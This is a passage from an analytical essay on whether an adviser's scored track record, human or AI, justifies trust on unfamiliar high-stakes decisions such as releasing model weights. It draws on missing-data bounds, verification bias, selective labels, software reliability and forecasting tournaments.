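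The assumption of equal accuracy can be wrong even if nothing in the record suggests it. Suppose the company actually made 600 moderately novel decisions but scored only the 200 whose results came in quickly. The adviser was right in 70% of those but, though nobody knew it, in only 55% of the other 400. Its accuracy across all 600 was then 60%, and the corrected figure for next year should have been 66% instead of 74%.

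The company could guard against this by dividing its decisions more finely, for instance by separating moderately novel decisions with short horizons from those with long ones. Finer divisions make it more plausible that accuracy is constant within each kind, but they also leave fewer scored decisions in each, and eventually some kinds have none. If the company counted every difference, each decision would be the only one of its kind, which is close to what Shackle believed about crucial decisions. Someone therefore has to judge which differences matter, and for a kind of decision that has no scores, that judgment can't be based on them.

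### Kinds of decision that nobody has scored

Now suppose that half of next year's decisions are of a kind the company has never scored, such as whether to publish a model with abilities that no earlier model had. Another 10% are routine and 40% are moderately novel. The familiar half contributes 0.1 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% = 37 percentage points to the adviser's overall accuracy. The unfamiliar half could contribute anything from 0 points, if the adviser is always wrong, to 50 points, if it is always right. The adviser's overall accuracy could therefore be anything from 37% to 87%.

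Intervals like this are called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski, who proposed the approach in 1989 for surveys and other data with missing answers. The method fills in every missing result with the worst possible value, then with the best, and reports both totals. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that the width of the interval for a proportion equals the share of results that are missing. Half are missing here, so the interval is 50 points wide. A record of a million decisions would make the two ends more exact, but they would still be 50 points apart.

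According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used such intervals for surveys in 1953 but gave them up because they were often too wide to be useful. But a wide interval accurately reflects what the data show by themselves. Anyone who reports a narrower one has added an assumption, which others can then accept or reject.

| Assumption about the never-scored half | Accuracy on all target decisions |
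|---|---|
| None | 37% to 87% |
| At most 70%, as on moderately novel decisions | 37% to 72% |
| Within 20 points of that 70% | 62% to 82% |
| Between 50% and 70% | 62% to 72% |
| The same as on the familiar half | 74% |

Only the assumption in the last row gives a single figure. It treats the results as missing purely by chance, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* warns that this may greatly reduce credibility. It would do so here, because the results are missing due to the decisions being unfamiliar, having distant consequences or having disputed aims, any of which could make the decisions harder to get right.

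The assumption that accuracy stays within 20 points is a simple form of what *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) calls smoothness, meaning that similar cases have similar average results. It is reasonable when cases differ only in degree, as patients aged 70 and 75 do. But somebody has to choose the 20-point limit, and a new ability in an AI model may abruptly change the consequences of releasing it.

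A floor of 50% is a stronger assumption than it looks. A coin would be right half the time in a choice between two options, but an adviser can do worse if the lesson of the familiar cases is the opposite of what the new ones require. An adviser that has seen a hundred harmless releases might recommend publication every time, and if models above some level of ability are dangerous, it would be wrong about every one of them. Assuming that good judgment is a general ability would also narrow the interval, but that assumption needs its own evidence.

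Missing results matter much less when there are few of them. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) uses the same split, estimating a treatment's effect where there is overlap and assuming the worst and best cases elsewhere. It shows that the resulting interval can be narrow enough to settle whether the treatment helps. Suppose that 18% of next year's decisions are routine, 72% are moderately novel, and only 10% are of the kind that is never scored. The interval for the adviser's accuracy is then 67% to 77%. If the company would gain from any adviser that is right more than 60% of the time, it can hire this one without knowing how often it is right on the unscored decisions.

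However, that reasoning applies to an average over many decisions. The board deciding whether to publish its model's weights faces a single decision, of a kind that is never scored. Because every result for that kind of decision is missing, the adviser's accuracy on such decisions could, without further assumptions, be anything from 0% to 100%, even with 860 right recommendations on other decisions.

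### When nobody looked: screening tests

Medical researchers have dealt with missing results for decades, because doctors usually give a definitive examination only to patients whose screening test is abnormal. Counting only those patients distorts estimates of the screening test's accuracy, a problem called verification bias.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 patients, and 75 of them agree to a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 also have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. A researcher who counted only the patients with biopsies would conclude that the scan had caught 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity of 91%.

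The standard correction, which Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published in 1983, assumes that among patients with the same scan result, the disease is as common in those who did not have a biopsy as in those who did.

Abnormal scans: 50 ÷ 75 × 100 ≈ 67 cases

Normal scans: 5 ÷ 40 × 400 = 50 cases

Sensitivity: 67 ÷ (67 + 50) ≈ 57%

The scan misses more than four cases in ten, which the uncorrected figure did not show. The correction reweights cases as the company did for its adviser, treating each scan result as a kind of case, and it needs the same assumptions. If the 40 patients with normal scans had biopsies because of worrying symptoms, the disease would be more common among them than among the other 360, and the corrected figure would be too low.

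The correction also needs those 40 biopsies. If nobody with a normal scan had agreed to one, the number of cases among the 400 could be anything from none to all 400, and the sensitivity anything from 100% to 14%. Even with the biopsies, the corrected sensitivity depends heavily on very few patients. If the biopsies had found one case instead of five, it would have been 87%, and if they had found none, 100%.

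Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which about a tenth had the definitive examination, mostly those with high test results. They set the test's true quality at 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. After correction, the estimates from five runs ranged from 0.55 to 0.85. They estimated that the 5,000 people provided about as much precision as 100 people who had all been examined. Similarly, a company with thousands of scored decisions, of which four were strategic, has about four decisions' worth of evidence on strategy.

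Doctors can at least make their record more representative by doing biopsies on more patients with normal scans. Whether a patient has a tumour doesn't depend on whether anyone looks for it, so researchers can collect some of the missing results.

### When the event never happened: bail

If a judge grants bail, the court learns whether the defendant returns for trial, but if the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody can ever observe what the defendant would have done. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). It arises whenever a decision determines which outcomes people can see. It makes it hard to test whether an algorithm would choose better than a judge, because the algorithm may recommend releasing people whom the judge jailed.

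A method called contraction compares an algorithm's bail decisions with a judge's by relying on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 cases to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants and the strict one releases 700, of whom 84 fail to appear. An analyst starts with the lenient judge's 900 and removes the 200 with the highest risk predicted by the algorithm, as if it had jailed them. That leaves 700, the same number that the strict judge released. Because the lenient judge released all of these people, the analyst can look up what they did. If 60 of them failed to appear, the algorithm did better than the strict judge, and the analyst didn't have to guess how any jailed defendant would have behaved. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) also compares judges with an algorithm.

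Contraction works because cases were assigned by chance, so both judges saw similar defendants, and because one judge released some kinds of people whom the other jailed. It cannot help with defendants whom every judge would jail. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. Reweighting fails there too, because no weight can make up for a group with no observed outcomes.

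For such cases, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that when nearly all experts make the same choice about a type of case, analysts can assume the experts are right and add their shared prediction to the data as if it were an observed result. The researchers tried this with a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate and learn much less about the children whose cases they turn away.

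In a partly simulated version of the hotline data, the researchers made the staff's confident refusals correct. A model trained only on investigated cases predicted poorly on these refusals, and tests on the investigated cases did not reveal the problem. In the real data, the model's predictions differed much less from the staff's judgments, so the simulation does not show that such failures are common. But it does show that a model can score well on cases whose outcomes can be checked and still be wrong about the rest.

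The remedy also depends on a trustworthy expert consensus. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a misconception. And a board deciding whether to publish a powerful model usually has no consensus to rely on, since it is asking for advice partly because experts disagree.

In a more recent method, from Ben-Michael and colleagues' *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a court randomly chooses which cases come with an AI recommendation, while a judge still makes every decision. Suppose there are 1,000 cases with AI advice and 1,000 without. Because the assignment is random, both groups contain roughly the same number of defendants who would fail to appear if released. If judges with AI advice release ten fewer of these defendants, they must also jail about ten more of them, even though nobody can identify which ones. Researchers can therefore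 measure how the advice changes both the number of people wrongly released and the number wrongly jailed.

When people make the final decisions, evaluators cannot measure exactly how well an AI system would do alone. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) illustrates this with small loans. If a loan officer refuses an application that an AI system would have approved, nobody finds out whether the borrower would have repaid. Suppose this happens with 12% of applications, and that refusing a borrower who would repay counts as much as approving one who would default. If all of these borrowers would have repaid, the officer was wrong about all of them, and if all would have defaulted, the AI system was. The difference between the officer's error rate and the system's could therefore fall anywhere in a 24-point range, which can be narrowed only by approving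 more applications or making more assumptions.

All of these methods use other people's results to estimate the missing result for one person. The lenient judge's defendants can stand in for the strict judge's because releasing one person hardly affects what another does. A board with one model to publish has no such stand-in, because a similar release by another company would change the conditions for the board's own release. Random assignment of advice would not help either, because it requires many decisions.

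### Long runs without a disaster

Boards may care less about an adviser's average accuracy than about whether its advice will ever lead to a catastrophe. They can calculate how much a record without catastrophes should reassure them.

Suppose a company has followed its adviser in 300 decisions and none has ended in disaster. If each decision carried an independent chance *p* of disaster, the chance of no disasters would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is just under 1% and lower when *p* is higher. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 1%. Dividing three by the number of decisions gives approximately the same upper limit.

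A 1% bound on the risk is a weak guarantee when the harm is very large. A company that makes 50 such decisions a year, each with a 1% risk, has about a 40% chance of at least one disaster within the year. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 decisions without a disaster. The same reasoning applies to self-driving cars. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that it would take 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that a type of car causes no more deaths per mile than the average American driver.

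The bound also applies only to decisions of the same kind as those in the record. Suppose that 290 of the 300 concerned patches that engineers could remove within the hour, and that only the other ten could have led to a disaster. The company then has ten relevant decisions, and the 95% bound on their risk is about 26%. If none of the 300 could have led to a disaster, the record sets no limit on the risk of a decision that could.

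The calculation also treats each decision as a separate test, which is a problem when the decisions are too similar. If all 300 were made in a calm market, they may amount to a few tests repeated many times. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that doubts about whether tests are independent can eventually undermine confidence in a system, however many tests it has passed without failing.

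### What software engineers add

Before a system runs, engineers have usually reviewed its design and tested its parts, and they would like to combine that knowledge with the record of safe operation. Bishop and colleagues show how to do this cautiously. They ask the engineers only for the probability that the system has no dangerous fault. For everything else, including how often any dangerous fault would cause an accident, they assume whatever makes the forecast worst.

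Suppose the engineers are 92% confident that a system is free of dangerous faults, and it then runs for a year without an accident. The method gives at least 95% confidence that it will run for another five years without one, if the system and its use stay the same. The worst case behind that figure, reconstructed from their formula, is an 8% chance of a fault that would have about a 69% chance of staying hidden for the first year and, if it did, about an 84% chance of causing an accident during the next five. A fault that caused accidents more often would probably have caused one already, and a fault that caused them less often would be less of a threat over the next five years. The year without accidents raises the probability that there is no fault from 92% to about 94%. Adding the small chance that a fault exists but stays hidden for all six years brings the probability of five more years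 without an accident to 95%.

The engineers therefore had most of their final confidence before the system ran. Bishop and colleagues calculate how much prior confidence the engineers need to reach 95% confidence for future periods of different lengths.

| Future period, compared with the accident-free run so far | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| One fifth as long | 50% |
| Equally long | 82% |
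| 5 times as long | 92% |
| 100 times as long | 95% |

Past operation provides a lot of support for a short extension and almost none for a very long one. This suits a cautious manufacturer, who can operate a few vehicles, wait, and then operate more. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes airliner certification similarly. Regulators cannot get enough evidence in advance for the tens of millions of flights a successful type will make, but they need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Experience from those months then supports the next six.

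The method depends on demanding assumptions. The chance of failure must stay the same, which is certain only if neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Future conditions must resemble past ones, so a summer of safe driving is not a fair sample for winter. Accidents must be close to independent of one another. A single accident destroys the confidence, because it proves that there was a fault. Bishop and colleagues consider the method suitable for simple vehicles in places such as mines. For self-driving cars on public roads, they consider it suitable only for the early period of operation, because a claim that such cars have no faults would be hard to believe. An adviser that gives opinions on war, law and technology is much more complex than a truck in a mine, and it is hard to see what inspection could justify 92% confidence that it will never recommend a disaster.

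Engineers have tried to relax the requirement that conditions stay the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) lets a manufacturer use a vehicle's safe record in an old setting as evidence of its safety in a new one, but only after stating how confident it is that the new setting is no more dangerous. In the paper's example, that confidence is 90%, partly because difficult situations make up 9% of driving in the new setting and 14% in the old. Without an earlier record, 200 trouble-free trials in the new setting give 84% confidence in the vehicle's safety. Adding 1,000 trouble-free trials from the old setting raises this to about 90%. Further trials in the old setting add almost nothing, because the remaining doubt is about whether the settings are alike.

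A company deciding whether to publish its model's weights could also proceed in small steps. It could let a hundred customers use the model on its own servers for six months, watch what they do, and shut off access if something goes wrong. That would be good evidence about how a thousand customers would use the model on the same servers. But people who download the weights can remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody is watching. The company could observe what happens under those conditions only by publishing the weights, which it could not undo.

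## Whether human forecasters' accuracy carries over

If a company assumes that good judgment is a general ability, it can estimate its adviser's accuracy on unfamiliar decisions more precisely. Researchers can partly test that assumption on people, because they have scored human forecasters for decades and can now check a few very long forecasts. In one field where the causes of events stayed much the same, people who forecast better over five years also did better over twenty-five. But strong general records were of little help in predicting the progress of AI.

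### Learning in one setting and judging in another

In the early twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital became famous for diagnosing typhoid at a very early stage. The physician felt each patient's tongue, predicted typhoid, and was always right, because the physician's unwashed hands were spreading the disease. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell this story as an extreme case of feedback that teaches the wrong lesson. They separate the setting in which people learn something from the setting in which they apply it. In a "kind" environment the two match, apart from random error, and in a "wicked" one they differ systematically. (Rittel and Webber's wicked problems are a different idea with the same name.)

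Hogarth and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who hires only applicants who score above 10 on a test. The manager sees how well high scorers do the job, but never sees how low scorers would have done it. Hiring another thousand high scorers would not help the manager much in predicting the performance of someone who scored 6. Hogarth and colleagues class this as a wicked environment because the manager has learned from only part of the range of cases they must judge. A forecaster's track record has the same defect if it doesn't overlap with the cases the forecaster must judge.

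An adviser's practice and a board's knowledge of that adviser both come mostly from questions with quick answers. Hogarth and colleagues observe that people often assume by default that the setting they learned in matches the one they are deciding in, partly because nobody is sure how to correct for missing cases. A board may know that its adviser's record contains no strategic choices and still not know how much less to trust the adviser's judgment on them.

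A mismatch is a reason to doubt an adviser's record, but it doesn't mean the adviser will do badly. Some kind environments are so noisy that people predict worse in them than in some wicked ones.

The psychologist Gary Klein had long studied the impressive intuitions of people such as fire commanders, while fellow psychologist Daniel Kahneman had long documented the errors of intuition. When they compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must contain cues that reliably indicate what will happen, and people must have enough practice and feedback to learn those cues. Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions, and some can detect a dangerous infection before blood tests do. Stock traders fail the first, because any public information that predicted a share's price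 would already have changed the price.

Some tasks in a job can meet the conditions for expertise while others don't. Kahneman and Klein call the resulting uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule among professionals. Auditors who are skilled with hard data such as unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Intelligence analysts and finance professionals may get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments, but feedback on their long-term judgments is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Kahneman thought this made them overconfident, since they feel equally sure of both kinds of judgment.

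Klein was more impressed by experts who notice when a case is unusual. Engineers and weather forecasters, for example, typically refuse to give opinions outside their area. An adviser with that habit would be very useful to a board, but the board could not rely on the adviser's confidence alone. Kahneman and Klein agreed that people cannot tell a skilled intuition from a mistaken one by how it feels.

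Their two conditions apply to intuitive judgments, which come to mind without deliberate reasoning. People can sometimes work out the answer to a question they have never practised, as astronomers did for eclipses. We can find out whether careful forecasters can do this for wars and new technologies only by checking their results.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest attempt to find out whether forecasters' accuracy carries over, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on particular threats to humanity and superforecasters, whom researchers had selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on questions that resolved within months. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with horizons from a couple of years to the end of the century. The Forecasting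 Research Institute, which organized the tournament, reports that 38 of the questions had resolved by the middle of 2025.

The organizers hoped to use accuracy on the early questions to decide whose long-run forecasts deserved more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of how likely various disasters were by 2100. The most accurate participants were neither consistently more worried nor consistently less worried than the least accurate. The correlations between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

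This result shows that forecasters' early record does not favour either side's view of the long run, but it does not show that long-run skill is absent or unrelated to short-run skill. Suppose a tournament has 80 participants, of whom 40 think a catastrophe by 2100 is fairly likely and 40 think it very unlikely. If the 40 most accurate participants after three years include 20 from each camp, the scores give an outsider no reason to side with either. One camp may still have much better judgment about the rest of the century, but nobody can measure that before the long-run questions resolve.

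A correlation near zero could also come partly from a poor measure of short-run skill. There were only 38 questions, and several had closely related answers, so some of the differences between individuals' scores were luck, which pulls any correlation towards zero. The scores did reflect some skill, though, since a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the third percentile of the tournament.

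Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A person could therefore score well by habitually expecting little change.

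That habit may explain a pattern in the detailed results. The AI questions below include scores on three tests of AI systems: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The AI figures are the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes, and the climate technology figures are median forecasts for 2024.

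| Question | Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| AI's score on MATH | Higher than expected | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | Higher than expected | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | Higher than expected | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $7.50 per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 |
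| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, per year | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.32 million | 0.60 million |

In every area, the superforecasters expected less progress than the experts did. They were more accurate than the experts on climate technology, which advanced slowly, but less accurate on AI, which advanced fast. Across the four AI questions, they gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%. The overall scores hide these differences and make the two groups look equally good.

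These separate scores matter more than the total for the board deciding whether to publish its model's weights. If the adviser got most of its 400 good answers by correctly expecting bills to stall and numbers to stay about the same, those answers are weak evidence of how well it can forecast the effects of a model that can do things no earlier model could.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. The organizers will also be able to check by 2030 whether the people who were accurate over three years were accurate over eight.

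### Forecasting AI in 2025 and 2026

Forecasters had a second test when AI progress sped up. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions by several groups. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters have the best records of any group on geopolitical events, but they had little visible advantage over the general public in predicting AI progress.

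Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and was more bullish than most of its members, predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems. AI systems had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but the best system had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

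Knowing the field did not guarantee accurate forecasts either. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve an open mathematics problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list, seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize for each. Their median answer was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and it seems to have solved one on the prize list in September. Todd had put the chance of that happening by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he suspected that systems which could solve hard problems with known answers might still lack new insights. His error was to expect too little transfer from those problems to open ones, so it would be wrong to assume that skill never extends beyond the cases that tested it.

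Forecasters did not always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks at a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against a result of 40.7%. The median was also about right on a test of AI research engineering, but it was 12.6 percentage points too low on simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on a test of hacking skill. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output or employment by now.

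The forecasts from these 18 months are also closer to one test than to dozens of separate ones. If AI improves faster than people expect, forecasts of mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue will all tend to miss in the same direction. The results show that forecasters with a strong general record can still do poorly when a field changes speed, but not how often this happens.

Todd attributes the errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress of 2024 would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. By the end of 2025, enough results had come in to correct the mistake, and the later forecasts were better. A forecaster who gets new scores every month can recover from a bad assumption this way, but the board can't recover from misjudging how quickly criminals will learn to use a model it has already released.

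### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Kahneman and Klein called long-term political forecasting a "zero-validity" environment, in which no available cue predicts the outcome, because Tetlock's 2005 study had found highly educated experts no better at it than newspaper readers. They also argued that twentieth-century history would have been very different if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody could say how.

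Most of the forecasts in that study covered five years or less. Tetlock had also collected a small number of longer-range forecasts, which became fully scorable only in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports the results. In 1988, 13 people, including four experts on the spread of nuclear weapons, estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people, including 11 proliferation experts and nine experts on border disputes and secession, answered similar questions. They also answered 40 questions about whether particular borders would change or regions break away.

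Averaged over all horizons, the proliferation experts had a Brier score of 0.034 on nuclear weapons, compared with 0.057 for everybody else. On borders, experts and non-experts scored about the same (0.097 and 0.092). The table's "base rate" comparison assigns every case the true overall frequency of change for that horizon, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
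|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Forecasters' errors grew with the horizon in both fields, but about 2.5 times as fast on borders (0.005 a year) as on proliferation (0.002 a year). Because both rates are rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.7. The base-rate score worsened by the same 0.08 in both fields over 25 years, so a greater rise in uncertainty about borders doesn't explain the gap. Forecasters were worse at telling which borders would change. After 25 years, the proliferation experts had half the base rate's error, while forecasters of borders did only slightly better than the base rate.

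This is evidence that, within a field, accuracy carries over from shorter-range to longer-range forecasts. The people who had the advantage at five years still had it at 25, though none of them could have had much practice at 25-year forecasts with known results. In the proliferation questions, when experts put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts, so they were not just predicting proliferation more often.

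Tetlock and colleagues suspect that the fields differ because the requirements for building a bomb follow from well-understood science, while the causes of secession are much less clear. They think a handful of questions might reproduce the experts' forecasts. Does the country have an active weapons programme? Does it believe its existence is under threat? Could allies reassure it, or other states pressure or pay it to stop? The answers in 1997 were still informative many years later, so Kahneman and Klein's first condition held better for nuclear weapons than the two had supposed. The results fit well with their general point that skill depends on the environment.

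But the evidence is thin. Only three countries in the questions declared themselves nuclear powers, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Those three account for about half of the experts' advantage at 25 years, as calculated from the study's averages. At five years, only Pakistan counted, and only in the 1997 forecasts. A government that checked the five-year scores in 2002 would have seen 0.02 for experts and 0.03 for non-experts, and could not have been confident that the gap reflected a real difference in skill.

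Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that would give forecasters a fair chance. They wanted slow-moving matters where change was neither very rare nor common, and they avoided questions such as who would be president of the United States in 25 years. They call the questions a "deliberately biased sample". But participants spent only about a minute on each country, and experts might have had a larger advantage with more time.

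Participants in the 1997 study also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat, a question closer to a board's concerns. The proliferation experts put the chance at 11% over the next 25 years, and the non-experts put it at 18%. No such attack occurred, so the experts got better scores. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if an attack had taken place in the first ten years, the experts' Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73. A single attack would have reversed the ranking, and nobody knows how close the world came to one.

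The groups' estimates barely differed over longer periods. The experts gave 29% for 50 years and 40% for 100 years, while the non-experts gave 30% and 42%. So even the experts' proven advantage on proliferation did not help in choosing between estimates for the next century.

Tetlock and colleagues recommend using the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score for forecasts of catastrophes. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, and it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If a disaster occurs, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98 and one who gave it 10% gets 0.81, which are both bad. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 2.3, so the first forecaster's penalty is twice the second's. This gives forecasters a better reason to take small risks seriously. But until a disaster happens, the forecaster who said 1%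 has the better score under both rules.

### People who predicted the last disaster

Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting a rare event can be a sign of poor judgment. They derive this from a formal model and find it consistent with two laboratory experiments and with the forecasts that professional economists gave to the *Wall Street Journal*. Ordinary scores are a poor guide to how well someone predicts rare events, but a board that instead hires somebody for having predicted one may be choosing a person with poor judgment.

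Suppose, for example, that a market crashes in 5 years out of every 100. A warning sign appears before 3 of the 5 crashes, but also in 19 of the 95 normal years. The chance of a crash is therefore 3 in 22, or about 14%, when the sign appears, and 2 in 78, or about 2.6%, when it doesn't. A careful forecaster gives these probabilities, while a reckless one says a crash is certain when the sign appears and impossible when it doesn't.

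Over the century, the reckless forecaster correctly predicts three crashes, misses two and raises 19 false alarms, while the careful forecaster never says that a crash is likely. Newspapers that remember only the crashes will celebrate the reckless forecaster, whose Brier score is 0.21, compared with about 0.045 for the careful one (lower is better). NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains the research the same way. People who use all the available information seldom make extreme predictions, because extreme events are rare, so those who do make them are more likely to be overreacting to signals.

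The argument depends on signals being weak. If the warning sign appeared in only 1% of normal years, seeing it would imply a 76% chance of a crash, and careful forecasters would predict one too. Strong signals are hard to find for decisions like releasing a new kind of model, so a board should be wary of an adviser whose main qualification is one famous correct prediction.

The same caution applies to people who were right about AI. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted AI's progress in mathematics. Schmidt may have had real insight, or he may tend to expect rapid progress in general, which would have looked just as good in 2026 but worse in a slower period. Distinguishing the two would require checking his other bold predictions, including the failures. The company leaders whom Todd scored have made more predictions, but almost all of them come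 from the same period of rapid progress.

A board that chooses advisers for their famous hits may therefore pick someone who exaggerates every danger. Checking a full list of an adviser's predictions guards against this. A board that rewards average accuracy over a quiet period may instead pick someone who dismisses dangers that have not happened yet. An attack in 1999 would have shown that the proliferation experts had made this error. The full list is much less help here, because it contains no disaster that could expose the error.

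### What the human evidence supports

The proliferation study is the most encouraging for the board because it suggests looking for parts of the weights question where the causes are stable. Two such parts are how much computing power it will take to remove the model's safeguards and how many groups will be able to afford it, since both depend on hardware and training methods. If an adviser has predicted such things well over one year, and better than people without its knowledge, the board has some reason to listen to it about what will be possible in three years. That reason is weaker than it would be for nuclear weapons, because AI methods change much faster than the physics of uranium.

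Other parts of the question are more like the border forecasts, such as how governments will respond to the release and whether rivals will publish their own models sooner because of it. The adviser may know far more about these than the directors do and still predict no better. Border experts had studied their subject professionally, but this gave them no measurable advantage, even on five-year forecasts.

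The board then has to combine these forecasts into a decision, and none of the human studies tested that step. Tetlock's participants predicted which countries would build nuclear weapons but did not recommend a policy for preventing it. Someone who correctly predicts that North Korea will get the bomb can still be wrong about whether sanctions would delay it.

The evidence therefore justifies some trust in a field-specific record at longer horizons, and very little in a general record when the field is changing quickly. It does not support a specific figure, such as a company's assumption that its adviser's accuracy on unfamiliar decisions is within 20 points of that on moderately novel ones. The proliferation experts' results would make a 20-point allowance seem too cautious, while the 2.3% chance that superforecasters gave the olympiad gold would make it seem too generous.

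## Whether AI systems' skill carries over

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on the kinds of questions used in forecasting contests. An AI adviser could therefore come to a board with a better record than almost any person's, but the board would still have to decide how far to trust it on a choice unlike any in that record. This is harder because developers train AI systems heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, so their skill may be more concentrated in checkable work than a person's is. Tests that come closer to strategy have given conflicting results. One model came first in one test and scored below the average business student in another.

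### Level with the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) compares AI systems with superforecasters on the institute's public test. The top system, from Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41). The same was true of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, though with lower p-values (between 0.14 and 0.16). These results don't prove that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters, because a small real difference could produce similar results.

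The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters last gave forecasts for the test in 2024 and the newest AI systems have answered different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty but warns that this method becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93.5% of the time. The professionals had won by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, so the bots caught up within about a year.

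Even if the bots have caught up, there could still be a real difference between them and the professionals. The professionals won the spring 2026 contest by 1.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated by Metaculus, that ran from a 4.87-point win for the professionals to a 2.37-point win for the bots. The result also applies only to the best systems. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

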